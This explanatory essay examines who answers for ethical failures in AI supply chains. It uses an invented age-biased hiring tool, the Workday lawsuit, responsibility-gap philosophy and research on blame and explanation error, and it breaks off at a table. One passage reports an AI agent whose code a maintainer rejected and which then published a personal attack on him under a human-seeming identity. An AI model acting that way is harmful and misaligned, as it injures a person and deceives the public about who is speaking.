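# Who answers for ethical failures in AI supply chains

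## Who is in an AI supply chain, and what does it mean to answer for a failure?

An artificial intelligence (AI) supply chain is the set of organisations that provide the data, models, software and services used to build and run an AI system. Few organisations build such a system alone. A hospital or employer typically buys a product from a vendor, which built it on another company's model, and that company gathered its training data from many places. An ethical failure is a harm or wrong to people that comes from how someone made or used an AI system, such as discrimination, deception or invasion of privacy. Working out who must answer for such a failure is hard, partly because so many parties contributed to the system and partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

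The supply chain is more of a network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model developers, searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 onwards, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. In its terms, an organisation is upstream of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is downstream. The same company can be both. OpenAI, for instance, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. The network also has loops, as when data from users goes back upstream to improve the model.

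### The parties

Chipmakers and cloud companies are part of the supply chain, but the choices that shape how a system treats people mostly begin with data. A data provider collects, labels, publishes or sells the data that others use to train or test a model. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides this work into creating, aggregating and hosting data, and notes that one organisation may do several of these jobs. Many data providers rely on workers who label the material by hand, sorting images, writing sample answers or marking which of two answers is better. These workers follow instructions that someone else wrote, and often do not know which product their labels will be used in.

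A model builder trains a model and lets others use it. An integrator adapts that model or builds it into a product, and a deployer uses the product in its own work. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model builders generally have more technical skill and money, while downstream firms understand the context of use better but depend on upstream assurances about how the model behaves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that the firms that customise a model for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically able than its developers.

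Then there are the users, who work with the system's output, and the people whom that output affects. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) separates "AI actors", the organisations that provide or deploy a system, from "AI subjects", those who bear its effects, and cites earlier research which found that the people harmed are often not users.

The terms for roles in an AI supply chain are not settled. OECD Watch's summary of the OECD's guidance on responsible AI groups companies that deploy AI with those that design it, and classes banks and hospitals as "AI users". EU law has its own precise definitions of "provider" and "deployer".

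### A tool that ranks job applicants

In an invented example, a data provider sells past hiring records, which consist of CVs sent to several hundred companies and a note of whether each company invited the applicant to an interview. A model builder trains a large language model, a program that learns to read and write from vast amounts of text. A vendor, acting as the integrator, buys the records and uses them to turn the model into a tool that ranks applicants. An employer licenses the tool, and its recruiters read only the fifty highest-ranked applications for each vacancy. After a year, the employer has rejected applicants over 40 at a clearly higher rate than younger applicants with similar qualifications.

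The vendor fine-tunes the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The model predicts from a CV whether the applicant got an interview. The training software compares that prediction with what happened and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) to narrow the difference, repeating this many thousands of times. If past recruiters passed over older people, the model will learn to rank them lower, even if the records show only a graduation year and not an age. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two real companies that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data and sold the results as assistants for lawyers.

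How the vendor accesses the model also affects what the vendor and the builder can each see and control. With access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the builder's servers and the vendor sends it requests. The builder can watch for misuse, change the model or cut the vendor off, but the vendor cannot inspect the model's internals. With an open-weight release, the builder publishes the weights, and anyone can download and alter them. The vendor can inspect more of the model, but the builder can no longer see how it is used or changed. In the example, the vendor uses an API.

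| Party | Contributes | Can know | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | CVs and past interview decisions | Where the records came from and whom they favour | What it collects, removes and discloses |
| Data workers | Labels and sample answers for the language model | Their instructions and the items in front of them | Single labels |
| Model builder | The general language model | How it trained the model and what its own tests found | The model and the terms of access |
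| Vendor | Fine-tuning and the finished tool | How the tool ranks trial CVs | The choice of records, the tests, the settings |
| Employer | Vacancies and the cut-off at fifty | Who applied and whom it rejected | Whether and how to use the tool |
| Recruiter | The final choice | The ranked list | Which of the fifty to invite |
| Applicant | A CV | Often only the rejection | Almost nothing |

No one in the table can both find the fault and fix it. The employer has the rejection figures but cannot retrain the model, while the builder, who can, never sees them. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) concludes that information about how a system was developed has to pass down the chain, and reports of problems have to go back up to whichever supplier is best placed to act on them.

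The fault could lie further upstream than the hiring records, in the training of the language model itself. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten language models a job vacancy and two career profiles and asked which person to call for an interview. They varied the name and graduation date on one profile to signal race, gender and age. They tested each model after its first training on raw text and again after the further training that makes it useful to customers. The finished versions were 3.6% less likely than the earlier ones to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. For one family, Olmo, the researchers had copies saved between training stages, and they traced the increased age bias to the stage in which the developer trains the model on example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in picking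 applicants by their skills and experience, so a developer could not leave it out without losing that benefit.

*BiasLab* (2026), by contrast, found that nine of ten models slightly favoured older workers when given general statements, such as that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones. A model can evidently favour older workers in response to such statements and still pass over an older applicant's CV. A vendor therefore learns little about its own ranking tool from a builder's general assurance about age bias.

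In a real lawsuit similar to the example, a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, sued Workday over features in its hiring software that score and sort candidates. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), a federal court in San Francisco allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's reply of November 2026. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. If accurate, this account describes an ordinary AI supply chain, and Workday presents it as a reason why the applicants cannot sue it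 as a group. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and a hearing is due in March 2027.

### Four ways of being responsible

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four senses of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O": causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. A can be a person or an institution. A can also be an AI system, but only in the causal sense and part of the role sense. Software can cause things and have tasks, but it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person, so it has no duties and bears no liability or blame.

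Let O be the higher rejection rate of older applicants. Suppose the data provider's managers knew that many of the companies in their records had favoured younger applicants, and did not tell the vendor. The model builder tested its model for age bias with general questions and found nothing worrying. The vendor promised the employer "a fair ranking".

Causal responsibility requires only that A was *a* cause of O, not the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The skewed records, the model, the fine-tuning and the cut-off at fifty are together sufficient to produce the rejections, but would not be if any one were removed. The test also handles duplicated causes. Suppose the records alone would have pushed older applicants below the cut-off, and so would a bias already in the model.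 The data provider and the model builder could then each object that the outcome would have been the same without them. Under the NESS test both are still causes, because each contributes a necessary element to a different sufficient set. Every organisation in the example is therefore causally responsible, so causal responsibility alone does little to settle who should answer for the failure.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that attach to a position. Testing the finished ranking for age bias falls most naturally to the vendor, since only the vendor can run the tool on trial CVs before anyone buys it. Porter and colleagues say such an assignment should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. If the vendor told one engineer to "make sure it's fair", gave her no data on applicants'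 ages and set a launch date three weeks away, she would be formally responsible, but the task would be vague, she could not carry it out, and it would conflict with her deadline.

Legal liability concerns harm that has already happened. In negligence, the broadest civil claim in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Discrimination statutes have their own tests. Contracts rarely help the applicant, because the parties who sign a contract owe its duties to each other, and the vendor promised fairness to the employer. The employer is the obvious defendant because it rejected the applicant, although it understands the tool less well than anyone upstream.

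Moral responsibility comes in two steps. An outcome is attributable to A if A contributed to it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. A is also accountable, and so deserves blame, if A fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The data provider's managers meet all these conditions, because they knew about the skew and could have disclosed it but kept quiet. The recruiter meets almost none, since she saw fifty names and could not tell who was missing. Who is responsible for the outcome therefore depends on which sense of responsibility is meant. All the organisations caused it, the vendor had the job of catching it, the employer is most likely to pay, and the data provider's managers deserve the most blame.

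Liability requires both causation and a legal duty, and moral attributability requires causation, but neither causation nor a duty is sufficient by itself. Showing that a company had a duty, or that its product was a cause, is therefore only part of the case against it.

### Two kinds of responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when someone is harmed and no one can fittingly, or in practice, be made to answer for it. The phrase goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) summarizes his argument as follows: machines that learn can behave in ways no human could have predicted, so no human can be held responsible. Later writers widened the idea. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists separate gaps in culpability, moral accountability, accountability to the public, and the active duty to prevent harm.

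For supply chains, the most useful distinction is between "fittingly" and "in practice". The example would be different if the data provider had no reason to suspect its records, the builder and vendor ran every test a careful firm would run, and the bias arose from an interaction none of them could have foreseen. All of them would still be causes, but none would meet the knowledge condition, so blaming any of them would be unfair. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, show that the structure of a decision alone can create a related kind of gap. They define the gap as the set of outcomes for which no single agent is individually responsible, and prove that, when everyone has perfect information, a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which one agent ends up with the decision. Their theorem concerns formal decision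 procedures rather than firms, but it suggests that shared decisions carry this risk even when nobody hides anything. The gap is a more precisely defined relative of the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding any one party responsible for what many produced.

The data provider that knew and kept quiet does deserve blame, but it faces no consequences. Perhaps no contract or law required it to disclose what it knew, or the duty existed but the applicants cannot enforce it because they never learn that the records exist. Applicants may also lack the evidence they need. Bot Mutiny reports that in the Workday case, the company says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over in the lawsuit contained no age information.

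A missing duty and an absence of fault need different remedies. A legislature or a contract can create a missing duty. When no one was at fault, a new duty cannot make past conduct blameworthy, but it can change later cases. For example, once vendors must test for age bias, a vendor that did not know about the bias can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

People can also blame the wrong person, which hides a responsibility gap because someone appears to have answered for the failure. Porter and colleagues describe how the human nearest to an AI system tends to take the blame for failures further up the supply chain. They cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. In the hiring example, the person nearest to the system would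 be the recruiter.

Full accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, so it depends on that someone finding out about the failure. Companies seldom volunteer the information. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies involved made to the US securities regulator. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and in half of the incidents, the company's filings did not disclose that type of risk before or after the event. The filings are meant to inform investors, so they include a harm to outsiders only when it threatens to cost the company money. They would be unlikely to mention an older applicant whom the ranking tool placed fifty-first.

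## Is anyone to blame when no one foresaw the harm or knew better?

People are normally to blame for an act only if they controlled it and knew, or at least foresaw, where it would lead. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), applies both conditions to ordinary products. A man who burns his house down with a candle that worked normally is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because no user expects that or can guard against it.

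In an AI supply chain, almost everyone can argue that they don't meet one of the conditions for blame. The data provider did not build the tool, the vendor could not see inside the model, and the engineer had never learned how a hiring tool can discriminate. Some of these excuses are better than others, and philosophers began distinguishing between them long before language models were used in hiring.

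### Many hands and other excuses

The problem of many hands comes from the study of government. Thompson (1980) described it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* as it arises among officials who share in making a decision. He rejects the two usual responses, which are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame the whole group. He would ask what each official caused and whether that official acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

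Decades later, Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) rebuts some of the excuses, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". In the hiring example, the data provider's managers could say that the vendor would otherwise have bought equally skewed records from a competitor. But if that excused them, it would also excuse the competitor and every other seller, so no one would be responsible for the sale even though someone made it.

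Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, it was hard to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm", but easier to find who had skipped the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. Likewise, if the outcome is described as "older applicants lost out", no one is obviously responsible. Describing it as "the vendor released the tool without checking how it ranked older applicants" narrows the search to the few people at the vendor who could have made that decision.

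Thompson concedes that even after investigators have given each person a fair share of the blame, the harm may be far greater than the individual faults combined. He therefore proposes that organisations appoint named overseers, independent and well informed, to find and correct structural defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the defects persist. A government or a company can appoint such overseers, but this is harder in an AI supply chain, where no one has authority over all the members.

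The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, revisits her argument for machine learning and describes the other three. Developers can dismiss a failure as a bug, on the grounds that all software has errors. People can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. And companies can own software without being liable for what it does. In the hiring example, the vendor might call the age bias a known limitation of machine learning. The recruiter might tell a rejected applicant that "the system" did not select him. The vendor's licence might reserve all rights in the tool while disclaiming liability for its results.

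### Machines that learn

Nissenbaum treated "software always has errors" as a way of dodging responsibility, but Matthias argues that it can be a valid defence for machines that learn. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one, so she is responsible for the errors. In a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, training sets the weights, and no one can read rules from them. The developer can learn how the network behaves only by testing it. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error while in use, which inevitably produces mistakes.

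One of his examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting and loses considerable money. The system has changed its own settings since it was installed, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some harms.

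The argument fits the hiring tool poorly. As long as the model builder doesn't change the underlying model, the weights stay fixed after the vendor finishes fine-tuning, so the vendor can test what its customers will get. Matthias gives statistical tests little importance. He says that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given one will make no errors. But age discrimination is partly a statistical wrong. To check for it, the vendor needs to know whether the tool tends to rank people over 40 below similar younger people, not where it will rank each applicant. A large batch of trial CVs could reveal such a tendency. The model's opacity may excuse the vendor for one odd result, but it is a weak excuse for a pattern the vendor never looked for.

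### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias identified only one of four gaps, the one in culpability, or blame. They add that this gap existed before learning machines, since large bureaucracies and companies had long produced harms for which no individual was clearly to blame. In their view, AI makes such cases more common by making systems more complex and harder to understand.

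| Gap | What is missing | An instance from the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | The bias comes from an interaction between the records and the model that no one could reasonably have predicted |
| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's actions to other people | The recruiter cannot tell an applicant why he ranked below the cut-off |
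| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to the public | The employer is a city council, and the vendor will not disclose how the tool ranks people |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | The vendor's engineer thinks that fairness is the legal department's job |

The gap in active responsibility exists before any harm occurs and takes two forms. Some people do not recognise that they have a duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager, shaped by her education and business culture, who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their side effects are not her concern. Others know their duty but cannot carry it out, like soldiers who know the laws of war but have had too little training on a new AI weapon to use it lawfully. The two forms need different remedies. A course on bias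 testing would help an engineer who wants to prevent discrimination and does not know how, but it may do little for one who thinks that is someone else's job.

A gap in culpability also matters in practice, because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

### What the sceptics reply

Several philosophers doubt that AI creates much of a responsibility gap. One argument is that people can be blamed for a harm they did not exactly foresee if they knowingly took a risk of that kind. Sebastian Köhler and Johannes Himmelreich have argued, in different ways, that people who use an autonomous machine can be responsible for what it does even if they could not predict each of its actions. Matthias himself allows in a footnote that the elevator company might be responsible for selling the system without a proper warning. Santoni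 de Sio and Mecacci, who believe in responsibility gaps, agree that a manager can be to blame for harm if they put a car on public roads knowing that no one can adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the car's developers, who have less say in such decisions.

This reply also applies to AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision and so come closer than the hiring tool to the machines Matthias had in mind. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) warn that agents with a reckless attitude to risk might open responsibility gaps and could also expose their developers to moral liability. Both can be true, because a developer may be unable to foresee what an agent will do on a given day and still be to blame for letting it take reckless risks with other people's interests.

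Another reply is that a responsibility gap need not matter. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe and criticise, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept the same of AI, provided that the technology reduces risk overall, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as technically feasible. Peter Königs has also asked when responsibility gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them.

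Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object that people still dispute what reasonable care means for AI, whereas engineers and courts have a settled idea of what it means for a bridge. They also fear that a standard of technical feasibility would let engineers decide when they themselves are to blame. They note that courts have moved away from relying only on professional opinion to judge medical malpractice, because that opinion can reflect the profession's interests more than the public's. The objection is especially strong for the hiring tool. A vendor could say that its tool is as fair as current methods allow, but the rejected applicants might reasonably answer that the vendor should not have sold it yet.

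Some sceptics think the problem is the word "responsibility". Daniel Tigard denies that technology opens a gap, because people have several ways of holding one another responsible and some remain available when blame does not fit. Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs would use more specific terms, such as accountability, liability and blame. His *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) argues, according to Rigley's summary, that a data scientist might answer for the bias that tilted a system's output, though not for the output as a whole. This is close to Thompson's advice to describe outcomes precisely. But Heinrichs also rejects group responsibility for developers connected only by having worked on the same machine. On his view, then, several people may each answer for part of what happened to the older applicants without anyone answering for all of it.

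The argument about knowingly taking risks closes the culpability gap in many cases. It applies to the data provider's managers, who knew that their records were skewed, and would apply to a vendor that suspected age bias but released the tool anyway. It does not close the other gaps. Even if the employer accepts the blame for buying the tool, the recruiter still cannot explain the ranking to an applicant, and a city council still has no explanation to give the public. Blame after the event also does not teach an engineer how to test for bias, although the prospect of blame gives her company a reason to pay for training. Nor does the argument directly settle whether people are to blame for risks they took unknowingly.

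### The developer who was never taught

Suppose the vendor's engineer, like many practitioners, has had no training in preventing discrimination. She deletes the birth dates from the hiring records but leaves in the graduation years, which still reveal age. She concludes that the tool cannot discriminate by age. She means no harm and does not know she is causing any.

Whether this excuses the engineer depends on why she did not know about graduation years. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In 1983, the philosopher Holly Smith distinguished the wrong a person does unknowingly from an earlier "benighting act", in which she failed to learn what she should have.

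She may ultimately be to blame. Perhaps the vendor offered her a paid course on bias testing and she skipped it, or a colleague warned her about graduation years and she did not look into it. In either case she had reason to think she was missing something and could easily have found out what it was. She would be more clearly at fault if she suspected a problem and avoided the test so as not to see the result.

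Suppose instead that no one offered her training or gave her any reason to think she needed it. The vendor's managers had decided not to train staff or hire a specialist, because either would have delayed the launch. The blame then passes from the engineer to the managers, who, by the test of Porter and colleagues, gave her a duty she could not carry out. On Thompson's account, the managers are not excused even if they too had never heard of the problem with graduation years. An executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable, and strong pressure to finish quickly makes them more so. Makers of hiring software have also had public warning. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) cites a 2018 Reuters report that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool biased against women.

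Sometimes no one is to blame. If the vendor had trained its engineer, hired a competent specialist and run the accepted tests, and the tool still inferred applicants' age from a feature of CVs that no one had yet thought to check, there would be no earlier fault to find. The vendor can no longer use that excuse once it learns of the pattern.

Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that tracing of this kind rarely gives a secure answer. If the engineer's ignorance is culpable only because of an earlier failure, that failure must be culpable too. But people often commit the earlier failure in ignorance too. The managers may have honestly believed that removing birth dates was enough and that training would be a waste of money. We then have to ask why they believed that, and so on. Rosen held that the search can stop only at someone who knowingly did wrong, and that it is very hard to be confident anyone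 did.

If he is right, most people who never learned to prevent ethical failures escape blame, and the gap in culpability is much wider than Matthias supposed, even for simple software. Under Thompson's standard, people are to blame if they didn't know what a competent person in their position should have known, and there is no need to search further back for conscious wrongdoing. The two disagree about whether carelessness alone deserves blame or only conscious wrongdoing does.

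For companies, Thompson's standard is the more convincing. The vendor chose to rank job applicants as a business and promised its customer "a fair ranking", so it is reasonable to expect its managers to find out what fairness requires. Negligence law also depends on what a party should have known. The standard is harsher on a junior engineer, who did not choose the product, the deadline or the training budget, and may have had no way to know that her education had left something out.

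### Whom the public blames

Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that a key open question is how much weight to give the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and indignation, when deciding who is responsible. Lima and colleagues measured blame in three online experiments with 1,153 people in the United States.

In the first experiment, 209 participants read about a software firm that used an AI system to decide whom to hire. The system rejected a junior developer named Taylor. Some participants read a rejection email with no explanation, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and some read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. All of them then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the firm deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

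| Reason in the rejection email | AI system | Developer | Firm using the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| Lack of experience | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| She is a woman | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |

An openly sexist reason sharply increased blame for the developer and the firm but did not significantly change blame for the AI system. An explanation alone did not change how much anyone was blamed. This suggests that having AI systems explain their decisions is not enough to direct the public's blame towards the people responsible.

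The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 participants, concerned a hospital whose AI system wrongly classed a patient as non-critical. In some versions the patient died. The death increased blame for everyone, but most for the hospital. In the second experiment, blame rose from 4.40 to 5.16 for the hospital and from 4.16 to 4.63 for the developer. Discrimination increased blame most for the developer. The researchers suggest that people assign blame according to what each party controls, since developers shape how a system decides and users choose where to rely on it.

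The results also bear on Nissenbaum's worry about blaming the computer. Many participants blamed the AI system, but those who pointed to its role blamed the developer slightly more than others did. In these experiments, the AI system did not draw blame away from people. A company might still use the AI system as a scapegoat, but these participants had not heard any company try to do so.

The stories were much simpler than a real AI supply chain. They had one developer and one user, with no data provider or separate model builder, and included nothing about what the developer knew or had learned. They therefore cannot show whether the public would excuse the untrained engineer or blame her managers. The third experiment touched on Matthias's argument by telling some participants that the system had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developers. This did not significantly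 change how much they blamed the developer, but it also barely changed how much control they thought the developer had, so the experiment did not really test whether losing control to a learning machine reduces blame.

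## Why does splitting the work among many firms leave failures without an owner?

Even if everyone who worked on the hiring tool understood age discrimination and wanted to prevent it, they might still fail. The data provider would not know how employers use the ranking, the vendor could not look inside the language model, and the employer could not retrain it. Better training or stronger motives would not give any of them the information or control they lack.

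### How knowledge and control come apart

The separation grows with each sale. The data provider gathers its CVs before it knows who will buy them, and it has no commercial reason to disclose their defects. The model builder trains its language model before the ranking tool exists, so it can test for age bias only in general terms. The vendor then chooses to have the tool predict interview invitations, although its customers want to know who would do the job well. The customers cannot change that choice after buying the tool.

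The employer makes the last decision, which is to read only fifty applications, and this can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that older applicants score, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation lower than equally qualified younger ones. If the cut-off lets through half of the younger applicants, an older applicant is about 84% as likely to pass as a younger one. With the same software and a cut-off that lets through only 5% of younger applicants, that figure falls to about 65%. A vendor that tested its tool with a generous cut-off would therefore underestimate the harm under a strict one, and an employer that chose a strict cut-off might not realise that it was magnifying a bias.

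*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives several reasons why an organisation at the end of the supply chain may not know about risks that others built in. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also come from the way several firms' technologies interact, and appear only once someone uses the finished system. Compulsory disclosure would help only with confidentiality, because a supplier can't disclose a risk it has not noticed, or one that does not exist until a customer combines its product with someone else's.

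### Linked services and the accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, trace the problem to a change in how companies make software. Developers used to build other people's components into a product and ship it, but now they often rent components as online services, which the suppliers continue to run and control. Even a home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that other organisations own. These organisations may not know of one another, let alone have agreed to work together.

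The organisations involved can also change from one use to the next. In one example, one service detects a face in a video, a second then identifies the person, and a third raises an alert. If the first service detects no face, the others are not used. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell which firms contributed to a result until after the system has produced it.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see who else is involved or what they do. A firm generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the firms one step beyond them. In the hiring example, the employer knows the vendor and may know whose language model it uses. The employer has probably never heard of the data provider, let alone the companies whose recruiters made the original decisions.

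Splitting the work among many firms undermines a common safeguard, which is requiring a risk assessment before an AI system is used. A proper assessment requires knowing both how the system was made and how people will use it, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no single party knows enough about both. Suppliers could ask customers about their plans, as banks do, but they would learn about only a step or two of the supply chain. Documentation of a single dataset or model also includes little about the connections between firms.

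The argument rests on examples and legal analysis rather than measurements, and it applies better to some firms than to others. The builder of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything its customers will do, but the vendor of a hiring tool knows that employers will rank applicants with it and can ask them where they set the cut-off. The vendor's limited view of the supply chain is a good excuse only for more distant matters, such as who labelled the language model's training data.

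Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, published a review of the paper that goes further, concluding that it may be impossible to identify which firm or combination of firms caused a given output. That is plausible for one applicant's rejection. But someone could test the cause of a pattern across thousands of applicants by retraining the tool on different records and checking whether the age gap shrinks, though they would need access to both the records and the model.

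*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system for AI agents, that submitted code to a well-known software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer under a human-seeming identity. The person running the agent was the party closest to the attack, yet no one could identify that person for more than a week. OpenClaw's developers, the model provider and the plug-in developers were even further removed.

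Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements no amount of effort can achieve accountability unless the arrangement itself changes. The OpenClaw case supports this, but the change needed there was modest. The most immediate obstacle was the operator's anonymity, and requiring operators to identify themselves would have removed it.

### Large suppliers and distant ones

The firms in a supply chain do not depend on one another equally. The hiring vendor cannot sell its tool without the language model, while the model builder has many other customers and would lose little if this one left. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this imbalance lets large suppliers dictate terms, change or withdraw a service, and disclaim responsibility for what customers do with it. They single out Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because the same cloud company may rent computers to the model builder, host the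 vendor's product and sell AI models of its own.

Supply chains also cross borders. Companies can send data cleaning and labelling to countries where wages are low and labour or privacy protections are weaker, which lowers their costs and legal risk. Some laws, including the EU's data protection law, apply to companies abroad, but enforcing them there is difficult. A rejected applicant who needed evidence from a foreign labelling contractor would first have to find out that the contractor existed.

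Cen and colleagues, who mapped the AI supply chain, also measured how concentrated it is. Their month-by month Google searches had yielded over 13,000 documents by the end of October 2026. They ran a language model over each document twice to extract the relationships described there, such as an investment or the supply of a model. They then checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand, confirming 45 in full and finding one error. They could not verify the other four. After removing rarely mentioned organisations and unclear links, they had a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

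| Ties between companies | Number of companies | Share held by the top 10% | Number of equal companies that would be as concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

Ties in computing and hardware, for example, are as concentrated as if 18 companies shared them equally (last column). Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties overall.

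These figures count reported relationships, not money or how much firms depend on each other. The search missed private deals, and because it began with large model developers, they were likely to appear central. The mapping is good evidence that a few companies take part in a great many supply chains, but weaker evidence about data providers, which the search covered less thoroughly.

A map like this can help people see past the accountability horizon. One path in it runs from OpenAI through Microsoft's cloud service to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. But the map connects organisations, not products, so an employer might learn that its vendor deals with OpenAI but not which version of which model ranked its applicants. Information about these links also dates quickly. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023 that customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft,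 but an April 2026 article in the new dataset describes that partnership as no longer exclusive.

Concentration makes some failures easier to fix, because a large model builder can correct a bias for all its customers at once. But its mistakes spread just as widely, and the Jotwell review warns that rules aimed at the largest companies could protect them from smaller competitors.

### Explanations lose accuracy along the way

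Even when suppliers share information, it can become less accurate as it passes from firm to firm. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a hiring tool that relies on several firms' models, for example to process CVs and recommendation letters. The tool's developer must explain each decision but can examine only its own model, so it has to combine its explanation with those of its suppliers.

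A common kind of explanation estimates how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose one more year of experience adds 2 points to a supplier's skills score, and each of those points adds 3 to the final ranking score. The extra year then adds 6 points to the final score. If each firm's estimate is 20% too high, the combined estimate is 2.4 × 3.6 = 8.64, which is 44% too high.

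For a simple chain of *d* models, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most

*C*^(*d*−1) × *E* + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2)),

where *E* is the error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the explanations are. If *C* is 2 and there are five models, the original error can grow sixteenfold, and the later firms add errors of their own. The growth is exponential only if *C* is greater than 1, and the formula gives an upper limit, not a typical result.

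They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, varying the length of the supply chain and the number of suppliers at each stage. In each of 50 trials, they explained 100 decisions both by combining the separate explanations and by testing the whole system at once. The two methods agreed less as the supply chain grew longer or wider. The combined explanations also consistently overstated how much a person would have to change to get a different decision. A rejected applicant might spend years gaining experience that a different decision did not require.

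The simulations show that the problem exists but not how serious it is in real hiring tools. It is also sometimes avoidable, because a vendor could often explain the whole system by running it hundreds or thousands of times with slightly different inputs. Hopkins and colleagues assume that most vendors would not do this, because the extra runs could make their API bills many times larger. Some of the inaccuracy therefore comes from the vendor's decision to save money, and the vendor can answer for that decision.

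### Why fair parts can make an unfair whole

A natural remedy would be to have each firm test its own part and certify it as fair. Suppose an employer uses two automated screens from different vendors, one for recent qualifications and one for management experience. Each vendor tests its screen on the same 200 well-qualified applicants and finds that it passes older and younger ones at the same rate.

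| Group | Pass the qualifications screen | Pass the management screen | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 younger applicants | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 100 older applicants | 50 | 50 | 10 |

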